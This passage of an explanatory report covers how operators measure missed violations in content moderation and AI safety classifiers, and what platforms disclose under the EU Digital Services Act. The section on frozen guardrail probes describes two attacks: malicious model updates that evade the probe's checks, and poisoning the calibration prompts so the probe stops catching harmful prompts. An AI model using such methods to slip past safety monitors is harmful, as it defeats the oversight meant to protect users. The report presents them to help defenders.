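where ρ(ℓ) is the correlation between estimates ℓ days apart. If that correlation is 0.3 after one day, 0.09 after two and so on, the factor is about 1.7, and the detectable change grows from 5% to 6.5%. Dobi and colleagues therefore treat their formula as a best case and check it against past fluctuations.

In many policy areas, they find, labelling mistakes and changes in what people post cause more of the daily variation than sampling error does. Labelling more items won't reduce the variation from either. When a weekly shift exceeds the smallest detectable change, Pinterest's system alerts an employee on call, and the labelling model judges the same items again. Specialists then check the violating items that contribute most to the estimate. If the labelling model was at fault, the company corrects the estimates for the affected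 days.

### The same gate on an updated model

A gate's behaviour can also change when nobody has edited the gate. If the gate is a probe, for instance, updating the model it protects changes the activations it reads. Shire and Kim (2026) measured the effect in *Operating-Point Failure of Frozen Guardrail Probes Under Backbone Updates*. They trained probes to recognise harmful prompts and set each threshold to flag 1% of harmless ones. They then replaced the underlying model with a later version and left the probes and thresholds unchanged.

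They made 18 such comparisons, using 16 updates of publicly available models with up to 9 billion parameters. In ten comparisons, the share of harmless prompts that the probes flagged at least doubled. The largest rise was from 1.01% to 15.12%, after they swapped Mistral-7B for the version trained to follow instructions. The probes in these ten also caught more harmful prompts, so users would probably have complained and the operator would have noticed.

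When Shire and Kim moved a probe from version 0.1 of Mistral-7B-Instruct to version 0.2, the share of harmful prompts it caught fell from 73.8% to 36.5%. Because it also flagged only about a twentieth as many harmless prompts, an operator watching complaints would have thought the probe had improved.

AUC, which many developers use to test classifiers, barely changed. It fell from 0.978 to 0.973 in the Mistral-7B-Instruct case and never changed by more than 0.006 in the 18 comparisons. AUC depends only on the order of the scores. If an update lowers every score by the same amount, AUC stays the same, but fewer harmful prompts reach the threshold.

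Shire and Kim also tested a check that needs no new labels. The operator saves the harmless prompts it used to set the threshold and scores them again on the updated model. It then uses the mean and spread of the new scores to estimate what share of harmless prompts now score above the threshold. For example, if scores follow a bell curve and the threshold was 2.33 standard deviations above the mean, 1% of harmless prompts would score above it. If the update raised the mean by one standard deviation, about 9% would.

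In a test on the first nine comparisons, with the models read at many layers, the check flagged 91.8% of the cases in which the false-positive rate had at least doubled or halved, and cleared 89.8% of the others. A rule using AUC flagged only 1.9% of the cases in which the rate had changed that much.

The check uses only harmless prompts, so it can't measure recall. A sharp fall in the share of harmless prompts flagged is a useful warning that the gate may also be catching fewer harmful ones, but recall can fall without that warning. Shire and Kim trained malicious updates that lowered the scores of harmful prompts in just one category. For one of the three categories they targeted, three of five attempts reduced detection by at least 10 percentage points without setting off either the AUC rule or the check on harmless prompts. A test on 47 to 99 labelled harmful prompts per category that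 the attack hadn't used caught all three.

Resetting the threshold with the saved harmless prompts brought the false-positive rate back to its target in the first nine comparisons, but it didn't always restore recall. On one dataset, the Mistral-7B probe caught 35.1% of harmful prompts after the reset, compared with 39.6% before the update. The saved prompts also need protection, because slipping ten high-scoring harmful prompts into a set of 1,000 raised the new threshold so far that the probe caught at most 1.7% of harmful prompts.

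Only one of the 18 comparisons had a large drop in recall, so the study doesn't show how common such drops are. The nine comparisons in which false alarms rose most often also used a different prompt format from the rest, so it's hard to tell which kinds of update do the most damage. An operator should still rerun its frozen set, including labelled violations, whenever the protected model changes.

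### Monitors that need no labels

In *Reliably Detecting Model Failures in Deployment Without Labels* (2025), Nguyen, Shui and colleagues try to detect a failing classifier from unlabelled traffic alone. Their method, D3M, trains the classifier's last layer so that it can produce many plausible variants of the classifier. D3M then measures how much the main classifier differs from the variant that disagrees with it most, first on batches of familiar data and then on batches of live data. It raises an alarm if the disagreement on a live batch is higher than on, say, 90% of the familiar batches.

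In tests where the classifier had become less accurate, D3M's detection rate varied widely. With batches of 50 items, it detected the decline 99% of the time on images of lymph-node tissue from new hospitals and 74% of the time on a new set of everyday photographs. On heart-disease records it averaged 69%, with a standard deviation of 33 points between runs. D3M raised few alarms on hospital data that had changed over several years without reducing the classifier's accuracy.

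D3M's guarantees assume that each item's correct label stays the same and only the mix of items changes. A policy change breaks that assumption. D3M can also fail without a policy change if every variant is confident about the new content, which might happen with slang that none of them has learned. On their project page, Nguyen and colleagues say that the method doesn't yet work for classifiers that consist of a prompted language model.

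Amoukou, Bewley and colleagues (2024) adapt Podkopaev and Ramdas's test in *Sequential Harmful Shift Detection Without Labels*. They train a second model to predict where the main one will make large errors, then monitor the share of live items with high predicted errors. The predictions can be quite inaccurate, because they only have to separate large errors from small ones. On four datasets with artificial shifts, the method detected 83% of harmful changes, and 11% of its alarms were false. On US census data from other states and years, it detected 48% of harmful changes, and about 2% of its alarms were false.

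This method assumes that the share of items wrongly predicted to have large errors doesn't grow. Amoukou and colleagues found that this held in only about half of their tests. The violations were small, often less than 0.01, and did little harm in their experiments. For the gate in the running example, however, 0.01 would be about 10,000 items per million, compared with 200 misses.

Neither paper tested a content-safety gate, and the errors both methods had to find were far more common than a gate's misses. An operator could still use their alarms to decide when to have people review extra items, but the absence of an alarm from either method shouldn't count as evidence that misses haven't increased.

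### Retraining on the second model's verdicts

Retraining the gate directly on the second model's verdicts saves the time needed to review disagreements, but it can make the gate worse. In the four-cell example, it would add 2,000 supposed violations to the training data, of which 1,850 are permitted. Suppose 1,000 of those permitted items are news reports that quote threats, and the gate learns to block them. Disagreements of this kind would fall from 2,000 to 1,000, but the gate would still miss the same 200 violations and would wrongly block 1,000 more items.

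If the gate learned to copy the second model perfectly, disagreement would fall to zero and misses would fall from 200 to 70, but wrong blocks would rise from 700 to 2,170. The 70 misses would include 20 violations that the old gate had caught. The comparison could no longer find any of the 70, or any new kind of violation that the second model didn't recognise. Tian and colleagues similarly warn that when human labellers agree with one another but not with the experts, they may all have misunderstood the policy in the same way.

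The operator can set aside some human-labelled items, never use them to train the gate, and test the old and new gates on them. These items should include a random sample of traffic and as many confirmed violations as possible, including some found by means other than the second model's flags. If the new gate catches 15 violations that the old one missed, and misses five that the old one caught, it is probably better. Two equally good gates would split those 20 disagreements at least this unevenly only about 4% of the time.

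These items shouldn't be used to improve the second model either. At Pinterest, engineers change a prompt, test it on the golden set and try again. After enough attempts, some of the improvement may come from fitting that set, so the final version needs a test on items the engineers haven't used. Pinterest keeps its labelling model separate from the models that enforce its policies, and its measurement labels never trigger action against a post or user.

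An operator can safely train the gate on disagreements that reviewers have labelled. In the four-cell example, the 150 confirmed misses and the 1,850 false alarms are both valuable training data, since the false alarms are examples of content the gate should continue to allow. These disagreements do not include the 50 violations that both models missed.

### An alarm for missing data

A fault in the monitor can make the classifier appear to have improved. If the second model stops running, disagreements fall to zero. If reviewers read half as many items as usual, they will confirm about five misses instead of 10, and if the true miss rate then doubles, the count will return to 10 and look normal. The operator should therefore divide the misses by the number of items reviewed, and set an alarm for low counts too. With an average of 10, two or fewer confirmed misses would occur by chance in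 about 0.3% of weeks.

Comparing the number of items from each source with the number of verdicts is a more direct check, and it would have exposed the gap in Anthropic's contractor traffic. The operator should do this every day for both the gate and the second model. The list of sources should come from somewhere other than the gate's own log, such as billing records, because a source that bypasses the gate won't appear in that log. The operator can also plant violations to test whether a "block" verdict actually stops anything.

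If the second model returns verdicts for 99% of a million items, 10,000 are missing. If it tends to time out on very long conversations, those 10,000 could include many of the classifier's false negatives. The operator can compare the length, language and source of the missing items with those of the rest, and have people review a sample of the missing items.

The program that raises these alarms can also fail. It should send a message every day confirming that it has run, and a separate system should alert someone when the message doesn't arrive.

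## What do companies disclose about misses, and how does privacy limit the checks?

Large social networks publish estimates of how often people see violating content, and Meta also publishes how often its removals are mistaken. An outsider can't calculate recall from these figures. The European Union now requires platforms to report recall directly, but the numbers in the first reports are hard to compare.

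### Meta's figures

Meta defines prevalence as the share of content views that went to violating content. According to Meta's *Prevalence*, reviewers label a sample of views, and for some policies Meta samples more heavily where violations are more likely, such as in groups. If reviewers find too few violations for a precise estimate, Meta publishes only an upper limit.

According to Meta's *Community Standards Enforcement Report* (2026), the prevalence of nudity and sexual activity on Facebook fell from 0.10–0.11% in the last quarter of 2025 to 0.07–0.08% in the second quarter of 2026. The prevalence of violent and graphic content rose from 0.15–0.16% to 0.20–0.21%, an increase Meta attributes to real-world events.

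Some changes in reported prevalence come from changes in how it is measured. In late 2025, the measured prevalence of nudity on Instagram rose from 0.06–0.07% to 0.09–0.11%. Meta's *Integrity Reports, H1 2026* (2026) attributes the rise to better reviewer training and new review workflows, which changed how people labelled the samples. The report also says that Meta's next reports will use AI to help measure prevalence. Meta credits the later fall in nudity on Facebook to language models that closed gaps in enforcement, but a change in labelling could explain part of that fall too.

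In December 2025, Meta began publishing precision, which it estimates by relabelling a sample of the content it acted against. Precision averaged about 91% on Facebook and 92% on Instagram at the end of the first half of 2026. Meta also estimates how many removals were wrong. Meta's *False Positive Volume* explains that the company adds up separate estimates for each kind of harm because it acts on hundreds of millions of spam items a quarter but fewer than 10 million that incite violence, and applying spam's precision to incitement would give the wrong count.

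Nightingale reports in *Meta touts reduction in policy enforcement 'mistakes'* that Meta counted about 36.5 million wrong removals on Facebook and 16.2 million on Instagram for the third quarter of 2025. Meta described these as less than 0.1% of all posts. Social Media Today gives precision as 90%, which means about 10% of removals were wrong, a rate about a hundred times higher.

### Why these figures don't give recall

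At 90% precision, 36.5 million wrong removals imply about 330 million correct ones, which is the numerator of recall for Facebook's whole moderation system. To calculate recall, an outsider would also need the number of violating items that Facebook missed, but prevalence counts views, not items.

Suppose a platform correctly removes 10 million items and has a trillion views, 0.1% of them on violating content. Recall then depends on how many views the average missed item received:

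| Average views per missed item | Missed items | Recall |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 100 million | 9% |
| 100 | 10 million | 50% |
| 1,000 | 1 million | 91% |

Even this calculation is too simple, because some of the violating views went to items that the platform later removed.

Meta also publishes a "proactive rate" in its *Community Standards Enforcement Report*, which is the share of the violating content it acted on that it found before anyone reported it. This rate is easy to mistake for recall. If user reports led Meta to remove 50 of the running example's 200 misses, the proactive rate would leave out the other 150 and come to 800 ÷ 850, or 94%, while the gate's recall would still be 80%.

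YouTube (2021) said that automated flagging detected 94% of violating content. Google calculates such shares in its published tables from the videos it removed, so they leave out violations that nobody found.

YouTube's counterpart to prevalence is the violative view rate, which it estimates by having reviewers label a sample of viewed videos. Google's *YouTube Community Guidelines Enforcement FAQs* says that the estimate's 95% interval doesn't account for reviewers' mistakes. The rate also excludes spam and livestreams. It was 0.16–0.18% in late 2020, down from 0.63–0.72% three years earlier. The NZ Herald reported that YouTube wouldn't disclose how many times people had watched violating videos before it removed them.

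AI companies publish even less about misses in their regular reports. In the first half of 2026, Anthropic banned 11.4 million accounts, received 398,000 appeals and overturned 42,000 bans, according to its *System Trust and Reporting* (2026). These figures don't include a miss rate, and the number of bans isn't a count of correct blocks, because one banned account may have sent thousands of violating messages and Anthropic also bans people for using Claude from unsupported countries. The 78% from Anthropic's self-assessment study measures agreement with another model rather than recall.

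### The legal argument for recall

Article 15(1)(e) of the Digital Services Act requires companies to publish "indicators of the accuracy and the possible rate of error" of automated moderation. Wei and colleagues argue for precision and recall. They start from how lawyers interpret an undefined term in EU law, which can include looking at how a related law uses it.

Wei and colleagues note that the EU's AI Act also requires "accuracy" without defining it. A footnote in expert guidelines that influenced the act warns that accuracy may not be the best measure for every application and mentions false positives and false negatives as alternatives. Wei and colleagues connect these two errors to rights that the Digital Services Act is meant to balance. A wrong block interferes with freedom of expression, and a miss can leave discriminatory content online. Precision and recall show the two errors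 separately, whereas a combined score could hide the fact that a system removes far too much or far too little.

Companies also have a right to conduct business, so the reporting burden has to be proportionate. Wei and colleagues therefore tested stratified sampling, which reduced the number of labels needed in their simulation.

The footnote supports using other measures but doesn't single out precision and recall. The non-discrimination argument fits hate speech better than spam or fraud. The practical argument seems stronger. If the law doesn't specify a measure, each company can choose the one that makes it look best.

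To show that reporting recall is feasible, Wei and colleagues estimated it for the six Reddit forums where they had looked for personal attacks. Their figures are upper limits because they counted every removed comment as an attack.

| Forum | Comments removed | Attacks among visible comments | Highest possible recall |
|---|---|---|---|
| r/politics | 0.77% | 7.00% | 10% |
| r/AskReddit | 0.70% | 4.75% | 13% |
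| r/wow | 0.75% | 4.25% | 15% |
| r/pcmasterrace | 0.89% | 4.00% | 18% |
| r/sex | 2.06% | 3.00% | 41% |
| r/legaladvice | 7.65% | 1.50% | 84% |

The low figures are more informative than the high ones. On r/politics, recall would be only about 10% even if every removal had been for a personal attack. The 84% for r/legaladvice is much less informative because its moderators also remove many off-topic comments. If a tenth of their removals were for personal attacks, recall would be about 35%. The study also combines removals by people and by software, so it doesn't separately measure the automated systems that Article 15(1)(e) covers.

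### What the Commission asks for

The European Commission's reporting templates, set out in *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2024/2835* (2024), have separate fields for accuracy, precision and recall. Companies must explain how they calculated these figures and give a measure of exposure, such as the share of views that went to violating content. They may also describe other indicators, such as the miss rate and the false omission rate.

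The instructions for the European Commission's DSA transparency templates ask for recall "for automatically removed content". Removed content contains no misses, so its recall would always be 100%. To report a meaningful figure, a company has to choose a wider set of items, such as everything on the platform, everything users reported or a test set, and the Commission doesn't specify which. Davy writes in *The Missing Metrics in DSA Content Moderation Transparency* that the templates did not touch on metric definitions. This is a fair criticism of how the Commission handled recall, though it overlooks the templates' fields for precision and recall.

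### What the first reports contain

The first reports to use these templates cover the second half of 2025. Trujillo, Tessa and Cresci (2026) collected the figures from eight large social networks in *Disarranged Harmonization of Transparency Reporting by Social Media Platforms*. The reports disclose recall, and one minus recall is the miss rate, which is 48% for Facebook and 6% for TikTok.

That doesn't mean TikTok's classifiers are better. If a platform calculated all three measures on the same items, they reveal what share of those items were violating:

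violating share = (1 − accuracy) ÷ [(1 − recall) + recall × (1 ÷ precision − 1)]

The last column below applies this formula to the reported figures, allowing for rounding.

| Platform | Accuracy | Precision | Recall | Implied violating share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Facebook | 100% | 96% | 52% | at most about 1% |
| Instagram | 100% | 97% | 73% | at most about 2% |
| YouTube | 98.9% | 86.4% | 0.15% | about 1% |
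| LinkedIn | 99% | 98% | 87% | 3% to 11% |
| YouTube ads | 97.7% | 96.3% | 99.96% | about 59% |
| Pinterest | 92% | 96% | 93% | roughly 75% |
| X | 98.8% | 99.8% | 98.7% | about 75% |
| TikTok | 91.8% | 97.6% | 93.8% | about 96% |
| Snapchat | 84% | 94% | 95% | impossible |

Facebook, Instagram and YouTube appear to have measured recall on samples resembling ordinary traffic, while TikTok, X and Pinterest appear to have used mostly violating items. A classifier, user or moderator had probably already flagged most of those items, so the measurement would leave out misses that nobody noticed and make recall look too high.

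Snapchat's figures can't all describe the same items, because 94% precision and 95% recall would make accuracy at least about 90%. They may be averages across several systems. If other platforms also averaged their figures, the last column is unreliable for them too.

YouTube's recall of 0.15% would mean that its automated systems missed 9,985 of every 10,000 violations. The figure may be so low because YouTube counted only removals made without human review. Google sends most automatically flagged videos to reviewers unless it is highly certain that they violate its rules, so a video that software found and a person removed might count as a miss.

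The reports also cover languages unevenly, even though recall can differ a lot between languages. Trujillo and colleagues found that only Facebook and Instagram covered all 24 official EU languages. X covered seven, while TikTok, Snapchat and YouTube reported by country instead.

Anthropic also filed a report, but only for the parts of Claude.ai that the law covers. Its *EU Digital Services Act Transparency Report* (2026) calls the format "not always suitable" for such a service.

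### Why private conversations are harder to check

Outsiders could study misses on Bluesky and Reddit because anyone can read the posts. Only the company that runs a private chat service can sample its chats, and it may have good reasons not to. Meta excludes private conversations on Messenger and Instagram Direct from its prevalence figures.

A company could ask users for permission to review their conversations, but people who intend to break the rules are likely to refuse. Suppose the users who agree send 10% of the traffic in the running example but account for only 5% of the misses. Even if reviewers read everything these users sent, they would find 10 misses, estimate a total of 100, and put recall at 89% instead of 80%.

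Some business customers have contracts that prevent an AI company from storing their prompts or the replies. If these customers sent a fifth of the allowed items, reviewers could estimate about 160 misses in the other four-fifths. At the same miss rate, the unstored fifth would contain another 40 misses. At ten times that rate, it would contain 400, and overall recall would be 59%. Reviewers can't tell from the stored conversations which rate is closer to the truth.

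Deleting conversations after a fixed period limits later checks. If reviewers learn a new code word in June, they can't search January's conversations for it once the company has deleted them. Anthropic could look for misuse that occurred during its eleven-month gap in biological safeguards only because it still had the transcripts. Deletion also makes it harder to compare versions of a classifier on the same real conversations, and invented replacements may be easier to classify.

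The checks also affect reviewers, who may have to read threats or look at images of abuse. Using a second model to select what they review saves them time, but a larger share of what they see is harmful. Having two people check each label doubles the exposure. The Commission's templates require companies to describe the mental and physical support they give moderators.

### What the workarounds cost

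A model can label conversations without anyone reading them. But unless people also check a random part of each sample, as they do at Pinterest, the company can't measure the model's false-positive rate on private traffic. When violations are rare, even a tiny error in that rate can badly distort the estimate of how common they are.

For customers whose data it can't store, a company could run the second model while the conversation is still in memory and keep only the number of flags. A sudden rise would be a useful warning, but nobody could go back to check whether the flags were correct or the customer had started asking harmless questions that the model tends to flag.

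Clio groups summaries of chats, which protects individual users better than reading the chats themselves. But it can miss rare violations, so it can't provide a miss rate.

Reviewing only flagged conversations is easier to justify to users, since reviewers have a specific reason to open each one. But in the four-cell example, it would overstate the gate's recall as 84% instead of 80%, because it leaves out the 50 misses that both models allowed.

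Companies can find known images of child abuse by comparing digital fingerprints of files with those of the known images. These matches produced 12,614 of the 15,079 reports that Anthropic sent to the US National Center for Missing & Exploited Children in the first half of 2026. People don't have to judge each known image again, but matching can't find new images, so it can't measure how many of those a classifier misses.

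### Should companies publish miss rates?

Davy, a former data scientist on the safety team at the design company Canva, argues that counts of removals and appeals can't show whether moderation works. In late 2024, Meta's actions against nudity and sexual content roughly doubled in a quarter, to 66.6 million. Users might have posted more of it, or Meta might have caught a larger share or made more mistakes. Successful appeals also more than doubled, which suggests mistakes explain some of the increase, but many people never appeal.

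Davy points out that platforms, unlike criminologists estimating unreported crime, can sample their own content, and that they already do so internally. In 2019, an expert panel commissioned by Facebook asked it to publish both precision and recall. A company that publishes only precision can look better by enforcing its rules less strictly. Social Media Today criticized Meta on these grounds for presenting a fall in mistaken removals as a success while some harmful content was becoming more prevalent.

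Facebook told the panel that ambiguous cases complicate such measures. This is true, but a company can report a range that allows for the disputed items instead of keeping the number secret.

Differences in policy are a better reason for caution when comparing platforms. Google tightened YouTube's rules on online gambling in early 2025, and Google's *YouTube Community Guidelines enforcement visible changes* records that this slightly raised the violative view rate, though viewers hadn't necessarily watched anything worse. A ranking of platforms could therefore make those with strict policies look worse. It could do the same to platforms that measure recall on ordinary traffic. Comparing a single platform's results over time is safer, provided its policy hasn't changed.

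Publishing miss rates for each language and type of scam could also help attackers. If recall were 90% in one language and 40% in another, scammers might use the second language to get more messages through. They could learn almost nothing about how to do this from an overall recall of 80%. Attackers can find some of the gaps by trial and error, but a published table would save them the effort and the risk of losing accounts.

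Companies could publish overall recall, along with its margin of error, the policy version and the traffic it covers, which seems worth the small risk. They could give the detailed breakdowns only to regulators and approved researchers. Article 40 of the Digital Services Act already lets both groups request data, but only from the largest platforms and search engines.
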